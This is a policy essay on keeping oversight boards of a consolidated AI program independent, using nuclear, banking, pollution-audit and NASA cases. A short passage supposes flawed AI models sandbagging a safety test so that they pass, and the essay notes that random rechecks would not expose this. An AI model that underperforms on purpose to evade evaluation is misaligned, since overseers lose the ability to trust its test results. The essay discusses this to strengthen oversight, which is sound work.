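These figures depend heavily on the small loss assigned to a needless halt. A board that stopped every model without examining any would have an expected loss of only 1.9, nearly as good as the careful board's. Nobody could run a program that way for long, because the loss from never using a model is much more than 2. If a needless halt counted as a loss of 10, the careful board's expected loss would be about 2.5 and the blanket ban's would be 9.5.

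### Formal and real authority

The calculation assumes that a board with a veto decides independently. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why it might not. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. Some of the projects are terrible, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. If the boss learns which project is worth doing, the boss chooses it. If only the subordinate learns this, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that the proposal is better for the boss than doing nothing.

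Suppose a board learns enough to judge for itself in 30 percent of cases, and the program's staff learn enough in 90 percent. The board then has real authority in that 30 percent. The staff have it in 63 percent (90 percent of the remaining 70), although the board signs every approval. In the other 7 percent, neither knows enough to propose anything.

The sandbagging example shows how this could happen to a conscientious board. With the starting figures, the board should refuse a model if it thinks the chance of a serious flaw is above about 2 percent, because the expected harm then exceeds the loss from a halt. Its initial estimate is 5 percent, so it should refuse unless it gets more evidence. The program then presents results from a safety test that 90 percent of sound models pass but only 30 percent of flawed ones do. A pass lowers the board's estimate to 1.7 percent, and the board approves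 the model.

But if flawed models can also pass 90 percent of the time by sandbagging, a pass provides no evidence, and the chance of a flaw is still 5 percent. The board has the formal power to stop the model and would use it if it knew this, but it relies on a test that the program designed and ran.

Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss who trusts the subordinate has less reason to investigate, and that a subordinate whose boss often steps in has less reason to take the initiative. They list several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including an overloaded boss and urgent decisions. The board of a fast-moving AI program would probably be overloaded and have to make urgent decisions.

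### The 1956 dispute over the Fermi reactor

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, had to decide whether to let a consortium build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Walker Cisler, president of the utility Detroit Edison, led the consortium, the Power Reactor Development Company. The reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, would be a fast breeder, an unusually ambitious design that produces at least as much fuel as it consumes. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

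The commission took advice from outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the committee was worried because the core of the commission's own small breeder in Idaho, EBR-I, had partly melted in November 1955 during an experiment that went wrong within two seconds. The new reactor would produce about 60 times as much electricity as EBR-I.

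On June 6, 1956, the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could operate at the site without endangering the public. It wanted proof that the core would not become more reactive as it heated up, the way EBR-I's core had. It also wanted to know that melted fuel couldn't collect into a mass that restarted the chain reaction and broke open the containment building. Members' confidence that the proposed experiments would settle these questions ranged from 50 to about 95 percent.

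Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, also worried that a technology this new would bring surprises. He wrote that many of them would be "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that a prototype was the way to find them. Some members wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed.

Giving a board the power to stop work can change its advice. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view and let the commission decide how much risk to accept. He said he didn't know whether the commission should issue a construction permit. With a veto, the committee would have had to decide that itself, and it might have written a less cautious letter.

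The consortium had already chosen August 8 for the groundbreaking. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee in late June that he planned to attend, although the commission had not yet decided on the permit. The next day a dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safety committee's conclusions into the hearing record.

The other commissioners regarded the letter as an internal document. They asked Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to keep its copy confidential, and the Joint Committee sent the copy back. The commission's general manager refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan. Staff argued that it would mislead readers who didn't know about the discussions behind it. This was a reasonable concern, but secrecy also kept the people living near the site from learning that the government's own experts had doubts.

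The commission's staff believed the consortium could solve the safety problems before the reactor ran. They recommended issuing a construction permit and deciding later whether to let the reactor operate. On August 1 the commissioners agreed, three to one. Murray voted no after the safety committee's chairman confirmed that its views had not changed. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he said waiting might delay "a very important program". The majority decided not to mention the split vote in the press release.

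The commission had full formal authority to refuse. But as Mazuzan and Walker explain, its licensing staff had no research capability of their own. They got most of their information from the consortium and the commission's reactor development division, which were both working to get the reactor built, and from the safety committee, which had the most independent judgment but the least power.

### The committee's later approval

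Congress responded in 1957 with a law that required the committee to review applications for power reactors and made its reports public. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985) notes that the law also made the committee a statutory body. The committee still had no veto, but the commission could no longer hide the committee's objections.

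Three labor unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In a dissent, Justice William Douglas warned that once a company had invested millions in a reactor, the momentum would favor letting it operate. An AI program could face the same problem if its board allowed an expensive training run before settling how anyone could use the model safely.

By October 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had changed its mind. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) says that new research had removed the committee's earlier reservations, including evidence from fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union and from new cores in EBR-I. The committee endorsed operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat. The plant received its operating license on May 10, 1963, according to Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Independent Confirmatory Survey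 Summary and Results*. In November 1964 the committee approved operation at up to 200 megawatts.

Douglas might have attributed this to momentum, but the committee also had much better evidence than in 1956. Some of that evidence existed only because other countries had built their own fast reactors and shared some of what they learned. The board of a consolidated AI program would want similar evidence from other developers but might not get any.

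### A loose plate

*Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) gives the most detailed account of the warning signs. In June 1966 operators noticed that the sodium coming out of some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than the sodium coming out of others. By August the difference was 40 to 47 percent. The operators suspected faulty sensors and moved four assemblies to check. On October 5, with the reactor at about 15 percent of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted.

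Investigators took more than two years to work out what had happened. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, describes how workers cut into a pipe and, after two failed attempts, pulled out a crumpled sheet of zirconium. It was one of six plates fastened to a cone-shaped guide that directed sodium up into the core. Later that year they drained the reactor vessel and found that a second plate had come loose. Costello (1969), in a later compilation of the same title, judged this plate more likely to have blocked the sodium because it was flatter. According to Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, later calculations and experiments indicated that a plate had cut off about 97 percent of the flow to the two assemblies.

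Designers had added the plates late in construction as a safety feature. If the core melted, the plates would protect the guide so that the molten fuel would spread out instead of collecting into a dangerous mass. The designers later concluded that the accident they had planned for, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible, and they did not replace the missing plates.

The safety committee had raised the same danger. In a 1956 letter, it asked for studies to make sure that falling parts of the core could not suddenly form a critical mass. The plates, the part that caused the accident, were installed in 1959, according to Touran (2022). The committee may well have prompted the designers to look for a solution, but the evidence doesn't establish who chose the plates or whether the committee asked for them. Lochbaum writes only that "someone" brought up the problem as the design neared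 completion, and the committee didn't mention the plates in its letters of 1962 and 1969.

A veto in 1956 would probably not have prevented the accident. The committee's objections concerned how the core would respond to heat and whether the building could contain a meltdown. By its own account, research had answered those objections by 1962, so a veto would only have delayed the reactor by several years. The plates were already in place when the committee approved full operation in 1964, but nobody had asked what would happen if one came off. More power would not have helped the committee notice that flaw.

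Brooks's prototype might have done better, because it was meant to reveal trivial details that nobody had thought to worry about. But a prototype without the plates would not have shown that they could come loose. A sodium-cooled reactor in California had partly melted in 1959 after its operators also dismissed high temperatures as instrument errors. Lochbaum argues that the Fermi operators should have recognized the pattern. Evidence from another developer was available to them, but they did not act on it in time.

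Boards that can refuse permission often use that power to demand extra safeguards. Nichols and Wildavsky warn in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each safety device added to a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of it, sometimes creating new dangers. An AI board that required another monitoring system would have to review that system as skeptically as it reviews the model, especially if the monitor had its own access to the program's computers.

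The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) accepted a restart after workers had fitted guards to keep debris from blocking the fuel inlets. The foreword to the committee's collected reports describes statements of approval, "often with caveats", for the licenses of every plant in the country. The committee may have been a rubber stamp, but it is equally possible that companies fixed problems before it reported, or dropped projects they didn't expect it to support. A count of refusals would also be a poor measure of a veto's effect, because the threat of refusal may lead applicants to improve their applications long before a vote.

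### Stopping AI models in 2026

The nearest thing to a veto over frontier AI came in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis nonetheless treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

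The order shows that the federal government can halt a frontier model quickly without a new law. But it came from an executive department, not an expert board, and in November officials were still refusing to release information about their testing framework, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the withdrawal stopped a real danger or was one of the needless halts in the calculation.

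Competition probably made the withdrawal easier to tolerate, because Anthropic's customers could use OpenAI's or Google's models during the 19 days it lasted. If a consolidated program had to withdraw its best model, the country would have to fall back on an older one. After a merger, officials would be more reluctant to order a halt, both because it would be more disruptive and because it would stop their own government's program rather than a private company's product.

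In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more systematic approach through legislation. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

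The waiting period might help an overseer as much as the power to block. Urgency is one of the conditions under which subordinates gain real authority, and a fixed wait would give officials time to run their own tests before the developer's staff began to depend on the new model. Blocking a training run would also avoid the problem that Douglas described, since the government would act before the developer had spent most of the money. But officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, as the reactor committee had to judge an unbuilt reactor in 1956.

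David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Leading developers could afford the assessments more easily than a small newcomer, and they might help write standards that suit their own methods. But the wait would apply to developers with much stronger models, so it would restrain the leaders first.

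A regulator can also be captured without lobbying if it depends on companies for its information. Amodei's plan would at least keep several developers for officials to compare, so Sacks's objection may apply more strongly to a merger than to the plan he was criticizing.

### Races, blame and overrides

A race with another country can weaken a veto even when nobody challenges the board's right to use it. During the debate over the Fermi reactor, Representative Clarence Cannon complained that the United States was losing its lead in nuclear technology, and Strauss answered that the consortium was moving quickly. In the calculation, this kind of pressure raises the harm from a needless halt. If that harm is above 26, the board does worse than rivals, and if it is above about 37, the board does worse than no check at all. A leader who thinks that any halt would put the country behind China, and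 that this would be half as bad as a catastrophe, could reasonably want no board.

Both of those beliefs are open to question. A program with a six-month lead can halt for two weeks and stay ahead, so the harm from a halt depends on its length and the size of the lead. Officials might also overestimate the foreign program, as Team B overestimated Soviet bombers. A board that has to rely on the program it oversees for information about the race has given up some of its real authority before it looks at the model.

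Board members who fear blame may also refuse permission only when they are almost sure of a flaw, because people can see a delayed model but not a disaster that a halt prevented. Suppose this lowers their false alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent and the share of flaws they stop from 70 percent to 45 percent. The expected loss then rises from 1.7 to 2.8, which is no better than the rivals' loss.

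After a serious accident, the board would be blamed more for approving a flawed model than for halting a sound one. It might then become overcautious and stop 90 percent of flawed models and half of all sound ones, for an expected loss of about 1.5. With these figures, an overcautious board does better than a timid one, unless the loss from a needless halt is more than about 5.

The executive that appoints a board may also overrule it. A president could invoke an emergency, replace members who vote no, or leave seats empty, as happened at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that approval needs a supermajority would help, because a president would have to win over several members instead of one. But officials might still disobey the law in a crisis, especially if the work is classified and the public doesn't know that the board objected.

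In the calculation, a veto has to hold at least 65 percent of the time to do better than rivals. That figure assumes overrides occur at random. In practice, a president would have the most reason to overrule the board about the most capable model, whose flaws could do the most harm. If the board won nine disputes out of ten but lost the one over a model ten times as dangerous as each of the others, it would prevent less than half of the expected harm.

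## What keeps an overseer independent of the program it oversees?

The government that runs the program would also give a safety board its veto, budget and access, and could take them away. Forethought treats this as a weakness of any single project. Hadshar and Davidson accept that the designers of such a project could build in checks, such as limits on its legal powers and openness about its abilities. But these checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring them once it became hugely powerful, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to being robust enough.

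Competition also depends on policy, since a government could end it by merging the developers. But as long as the companies remain separate, they have reasons to find fault with each other that nobody has to renew, whereas a board needs someone to fund it, fill its seats and answer its letters every year.

How easily a check can be revoked depends partly on how many people have to agree. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the official in charge wants to weaken it. If that official can act alone, the chance that the check is weakened within eight years is 57 percent. If a second body must consent, and refuses half the time, the chance falls to 34 percent. Forethought gives no record of real overseers to test its argument against, but such records exist in pollution control, banking, nuclear power and spaceflight.

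### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row and could lose its license for false reports, but each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

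Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. The researchers made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
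- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeated ones earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers' own teams checked, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The changes cut false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors.

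The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 percent reduction, mainly from the dirtiest plants.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. The results do show that term limits and the threat of losing a license achieved little while the plants picked and paid the auditors. A consolidated AI program that chose its own assessors would have much the same problem, even if they were legally designated as independent.

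Random rechecks can deter cheating without repeating all the work. If 20 percent of readings are rechecked, an auditor who invents ten has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked. A verification office could repeat a random fifth of an AI program's safety tests, choosing them only after the program had reported its results. This would expose false reports but not sandbagging.

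Later events give Forethought's argument some support. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and expert rechecks in 2012. The first two took effect in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice about who audits whom. The rechecks, which software could not do because they require factory visits, had still not started in 2019. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or pressure from existing auditors.

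The audits themselves were harder to get rid of, because a court had ordered them. Industry sued to end the requirement and lost. The regulator also needed the court's approval for its improvements, which is why they took three years. An AI board whose powers are set in law would face the same tradeoff, since anything that makes the rules hard to weaken also makes them hard to improve.

### Banks with two supervisors

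An overseer can be too lenient even if the organization it checks doesn't pay it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied American banks that state and federal examiners took turns inspecting, usually every 12 or 18 months. The examiners applied the same rules and used the same rating scale. The law fixed the schedule in advance, so federal examiners didn't come only when a bank was in trouble.

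Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades in bank ratings and state examiners made 38 percent. State examiners gave slightly more of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks reported more bad loans during federal supervision, and some began adjusting their accounts before the federal examiners arrived.

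The evidence suggests that the state examiners were wrong to be gentler. States with a bigger gap between the two sets of ratings had more bank failures, and a bank that its state examiners rated much more leniently was more likely to fail later. These are correlations, so they are less convincing than the comparison of ratings.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, state examiners seem to have worried about the local economy, and they had less money and expertise than federal examiners. The study found no support for the idea that they were corrupt or hoping for jobs at the banks. The gap between state and federal ratings grew when local conditions were bad. An AI board that answered to officials who badly wanted the program to succeed might likewise be most lenient when a foreign competitor was catching up, which is also when the builders would be most tempted to cut corners.

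Supervision in the study was stricter before the rotation began, when state and federal supervisors both oversaw each bank in every period. Suppose a strict overseer catches 60 percent of serious faults and a lenient one 30 percent, independently of each other. They catch 72 percent if both examine every model, but only 45 percent on average if they take turns, which is worse than using the strict one every time. A consolidated program with two oversight bodies should therefore have to satisfy both at each checkpoint.

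Banks could sometimes choose their regulator as well. Agarwal and colleagues mention Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after its existing regulators became more critical. The thrift office also supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation attributed the collapse largely to slow corrective action, which it blamed on inconsistent oversight by the thrift office and the federal deposit insurer.

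The government later closed the thrift office and gave its banks to other regulators. *The death of a regulator* finds that supervision became stricter and the banks then increased their small-business lending by about 10 percent. Strict oversight evidently doesn't always hold an organization back. An AI program might try to change overseers, as Countrywide did, by relabeling a project as military or intelligence work, so a law would have to define the overseer's authority by what a model can do rather than by which department owns it.

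### Two supervisors for 500 lenders

An overseer can also stop functioning without anyone deciding to weaken it. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) describes the 1983 move of the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The bank supervised savings and loans, lenders that mostly financed homes, in five states. The official reason for the move was better transport, and the bank's president had stressed that he needed to keep the supervisors. But 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned instead of relocating. Most of those who remained were clerks or junior assistants, and only two field supervisors were left to watch almost 500 lenders.

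The federally chartered lenders in the region still had the same rules as those elsewhere, so Kandrac and Schlusche could isolate the effect of losing supervisors. By the end of 1985, the region's lenders had put about 7 percentage points more of their assets into risky real estate than if they had followed the trend elsewhere. Oil prices probably don't explain the difference, even though the region included Texas, because the pattern also appeared in Arkansas, which produced little oil, and did not appear at similar commercial banks with a different supervisor.

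In early 1986 the national authority borrowed 250 examiners and supervisors from the other eleven regions for six weeks. The extra risk stopped growing, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. But the borrowed staff came too late to undo the damage. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) report in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that the lenders became more likely to fail and that their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent ones.

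Forethought worries about a powerful project ignoring its checks, but an overseer's loss of staff can do similar damage even if every rule stays in place. The Pentagon's test office kept its legal duties when it lost more than half its staff in 2025. The savings and loan regulators could borrow trained people from eleven other regions. The overseer of a consolidated AI program might be the only body with people trained and cleared to do its work, in which case it would have nowhere to borrow replacements from.

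### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) describes regulation as the smallest of the commission's three main tasks. Most of its attention and resources went to nuclear weapons and to promoting commercial reactors. Commissioners had five-year terms and needed Senate confirmation, but neither protected them from a conflict of interest that came with the job.

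An overseer with excellent access to a program may still share its goals. Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sole responsibility for overseeing the Atomic Energy Commission. By law, the commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about all its activities, and the committee enforced this aggressively. But Walker explains that when the two agreed, the committee became a powerful ally that few people in Congress challenged.

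The double role also affected safety research. In the 1960s, utilities began ordering much larger reactors, and experts questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work after a major pipe break. The licensing staff still depended on the reactor developers for information, as it had in the Fermi dispute. The commission's reactor development division controlled most of the money for safety experiments. Its director, Milton Shaw, considered ordinary reactors a mature technology and gave priority to breeder reactors. A large test of emergency cooling fell years behind schedule.

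In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure kept most of the emergency cooling water from reaching the simulated reactor core. The equipment was too unlike a commercial reactor to prove that real cooling systems would fail, but the regulators had too little research of their own to show that those systems would work.

Public hearings on the cooling rules ran from January 1972 into 1973. The commission was defending rules for an industry it was supposed to promote, and experts from its own laboratories testified that they had doubts. The hearings led to stricter rules, so an agency with a conflict of interest could still correct itself when outsiders could question its experts. A classified AI program would probably not hold such hearings.

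In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian regulation in January 1975, with its own research office, and another new agency took over reactor development and weapons. This separation did not extend to the secret work. The agency that ran the weapons plants remained responsible for their safety, and Congress did not create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board until 1988. A consolidated AI program would resemble the weapons plants more than the electric utilities.

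### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had gradually come to accept these strikes. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized the "silence of Program-level safety processes", because safety staff who did not speak up could not act as a check.

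The safety offices at NASA's centers were not fully independent, partly because the programs they were supposed to check also funded them. A program could therefore limit how much checking it paid for. NASA also had outside advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, but they had no power to stop a launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." One model for this authority was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program. In a Q&A published by the Department of Energy, an investigator said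 that having to ask a separate authority for waivers creates a balance of power.

NASA first gave this authority to selected experts called warrant holders. Their funding came from a central pool, and they did not report to program managers. On questions of human safety, their authority was equal to the managers', and headquarters settled disputes. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) called putting this system into practice the biggest challenge facing Rex Geveden, then NASA's chief engineer. That August, seven members of the group reviewing NASA's return to flight warned that judging the agency's reforms one at a time might give too favorable an impression (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, 2005).

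By early 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, was replacing the warrant holders with engineers in NASA's existing departments, and the agency dropped the word "independent" from the authority's name. Griffin still wanted separate lines of responsibility, with engineers certifying the safety requirements, program managers certifying that they had met those requirements, and safety staff checking the managers. Engineers close to the work may notice more than a small group of specialists would, but they may also find it harder to object to a project their own department is helping to build.

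NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), an internal council reviewed this system 15 years after the Columbia accident and kept both its structure and its independent funding. One administrator had been able to redesign the check soon after taking office, as Forethought would predict, but his successors did not abolish it. They may have kept it partly because the accident was widely known. If a serious AI accident were classified, future officials would face less public pressure to keep the protections that followed it.

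### Which protections would survive secrecy?

The evidence supports some common protections much better than others, and secrecy would affect them differently.

| Protection | Evidence | Likely effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Funding that the program doesn't control | Part of the successful package in Gujarat; NASA kept it after Columbia | Can survive, but outsiders may not notice cuts |
| Assessors that the program can't choose | Part of the Gujarat package; Countrywide shows the danger of choice | Fewer eligible people, and officials decide who gets clearance |
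| Fixed terms | Weak; Atomic Energy Commissioners had them | Can survive, but a member who loses clearance can't do the job |
| Random rechecks | Part of the Gujarat package | Can survive if the checkers have a right of entry and their own cleared staff |
| Two overseers at the same time | Supervision of US banks weakened when they began taking turns | Officials may say that the second has no need to know |
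| A right to publish | Cases in which publicity helped, but no experiment | Mostly lost |

Fixed terms are probably the most overrated safeguard on this list. They make it harder to fire a board member for voting no, but they don't require anyone to fill an empty seat, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has found. A law could let members stay until their successors take office. It could also let a court or another outside body review any decision to withdraw a member's security clearance, though presidents would probably resist sharing that power.

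Random rechecks don't have to reveal anything to the public, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to give them up. But the program would have to admit checkers at short notice and let them choose what to test. A program can restrict such access without abolishing its oversight board, as the Energy Department did to its safety board in a 2018 order.

Losing the right to publish would matter less if someone outside the program could read the reports and act on them. In Gujarat, auditors sent their results to a regulator that had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten plants in the year before the experiment. Plants responded to honest reports because they feared such penalties. The reports of a secret AI board might go only to the president, who may already have decided to go ahead.

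Congress could receive classified reports too, preferably through more than one committee, given how close the Joint Committee became to the Atomic Energy Commission. The law could also require the board to publish the date and result of each vote, but not the technical reasons behind it. Foreign developers would learn very little from a notice that two of five members had objected to a model, but it would alert members of Congress to ask for the reasons.

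## Can a government keep rival labs inside one program?

Congress can act on a board's reports only if someone outside the model's own team can judge whether the reports are right. A government that merged the AI developers could keep such people by leaving two laboratories inside the program, each with its own staff and frontier model. One authority would own both, but each could examine the other's work. Officials could compare their results, and an unhappy researcher could move to the other laboratory. The United States has designed its nuclear weapons in roughly this way since 1952, so a government could learn from a long record of internal rivalry.

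### When two attempts cost less than one

The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that duplicate work can be cheaper than a single effort. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) goes through his example of an air force that wants a new fighter plane but doesn't know which design will turn out well.

Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a bad one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can pay for several prototypes at once and then finish only the best.

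| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month counts as $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| 4 | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |

The second prototype pays for itself because it cuts the chance of having to finish a bad design from 60 to 36 percent. But this assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently. If the correlation between their failures were above about 0.17, the second prototype would cost more than it saved. Above about 0.48, it wouldn't be worth building even to save time. The errors of frontier models from different companies have a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Those figures describe models' answers, not the success of whole designs, but they suggest that a second AI laboratory with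 the same ideas as the first could be a poor investment.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option, building one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this costs about $80 million on average but takes 66 months. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time. Fear of a foreign competitor is a common reason for wanting a single AI program, but it is also a reason to include more than one laboratory in that program.

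In the Manhattan Project, the usual model for such a program, US officials initially supported five methods of making bomb material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and carried four of them into production. The methods' ranking by apparent promise changed several times. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favorites, but it proved unworkable at the time, and officials canceled its production plant less than a year later.

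In Nelson's account, the air force drops the other designs once it has picked a winner. A second laboratory that serves as an error check has to stay open after that choice, because some flaws in an AI model may appear only after the program starts to use it.

### Landau's defense of overlap

Martin Landau made a broader case for duplication in government in 1969. He began with a flight he had taken that had to make an emergency landing. The rudder was faulty, but the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought government organizations needed backups too, partly because officials often don't know which policy will work.

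Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau, who calls every plan an experiment. Without a control, nobody can tell whether another plan would have done better. He wanted agencies to pursue competing strategies separately and at the same time. If an organization had only the minimum number of parts, he wrote, "error could not be detected."

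Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) describes how the Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch and learned that this was too much only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. SpaceX served as a yardstick, but it was a private newcomer with its own ideas about rockets. A second laboratory that the Pentagon had set up itself might have accepted the usual price.

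Doran writes in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that most scholars still think the government should remove as much overlap as possible. Scholars who defend overlap because it improves reliability assume that duplicate programs fail independently, but the software programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not.

People also behave differently from backup machine parts such as rudders. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) objects that earlier work on overlapping agencies ignored the choices agencies make. Managers decide how hard to work, and their goals may conflict with those of the officials above them. Two laboratories could each leave the checking to the other, or put far too much effort into beating each other.

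### How Livermore began

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) examines how the US weapons laboratories check each other. The laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government founded a second laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with it by using deliberately different designs. One reason was that Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Another was that a second group of designers would reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots.

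*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993), written by the laboratory's own historian, describes a less orderly beginning. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had obtained the site for a giant particle accelerator, which never worked reliably. In December 1951 Thomas Murray, the atomic energy commissioner who later voted against the Fermi reactor's permit, approached Lawrence about a second weapons laboratory. The commission's chairman had opposed the idea but changed his mind, partly because Lawrence could offer a ready site and a group of talented young physicists.

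Livermore opened with 123 people, a budget of $600,000 and no precise mission. At first it mainly supported Los Alamos. It tested its first bomb designs in 1953 and 1954, and their yields were so low that some observers called them "fizzles". The government kept funding the lab. Within two years of opening, Livermore had well over a thousand staff, and in 1955 its designs began to succeed.

A laboratory that tries unusual methods will probably fail more often at first. The head of a consolidated AI program might close a second laboratory whose first model was poor, or tell it to copy the more successful laboratory's methods. Either decision would look sensible at the time but would end the experiment Landau wanted.

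### Competition in the years of nuclear testing

Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, which produced warheads small enough for submarine missiles and helped improve safety. A third laboratory, Sandia, made the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, such as radars and firing systems. Sandia set up a branch beside Livermore so that each team of bomb designers had its own partner, and the branch took on much of Livermore's culture.

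Most of those results were better designs, not corrected mistakes. The best example of a caught error is the X-ray laser, which would have drawn its power from a nuclear explosion. Livermore's researchers had developed the concept and begun testing it when Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible. A safety board without weapons designers would have struggled to catch that error.

The United States conducted 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Formal reviews between the laboratories were less frequent in those years than they later became, because the laboratories could settle disagreements by testing. When a design failed, the three laboratories shared the results and looked for the flaw together.

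### Checking a warhead without exploding it

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so its weapons designers had to rely much more on computer simulations. Los Alamos and Livermore use different codes and descriptions of how plutonium behaves. The two teams tend to trust similar results and try to explain any differences.

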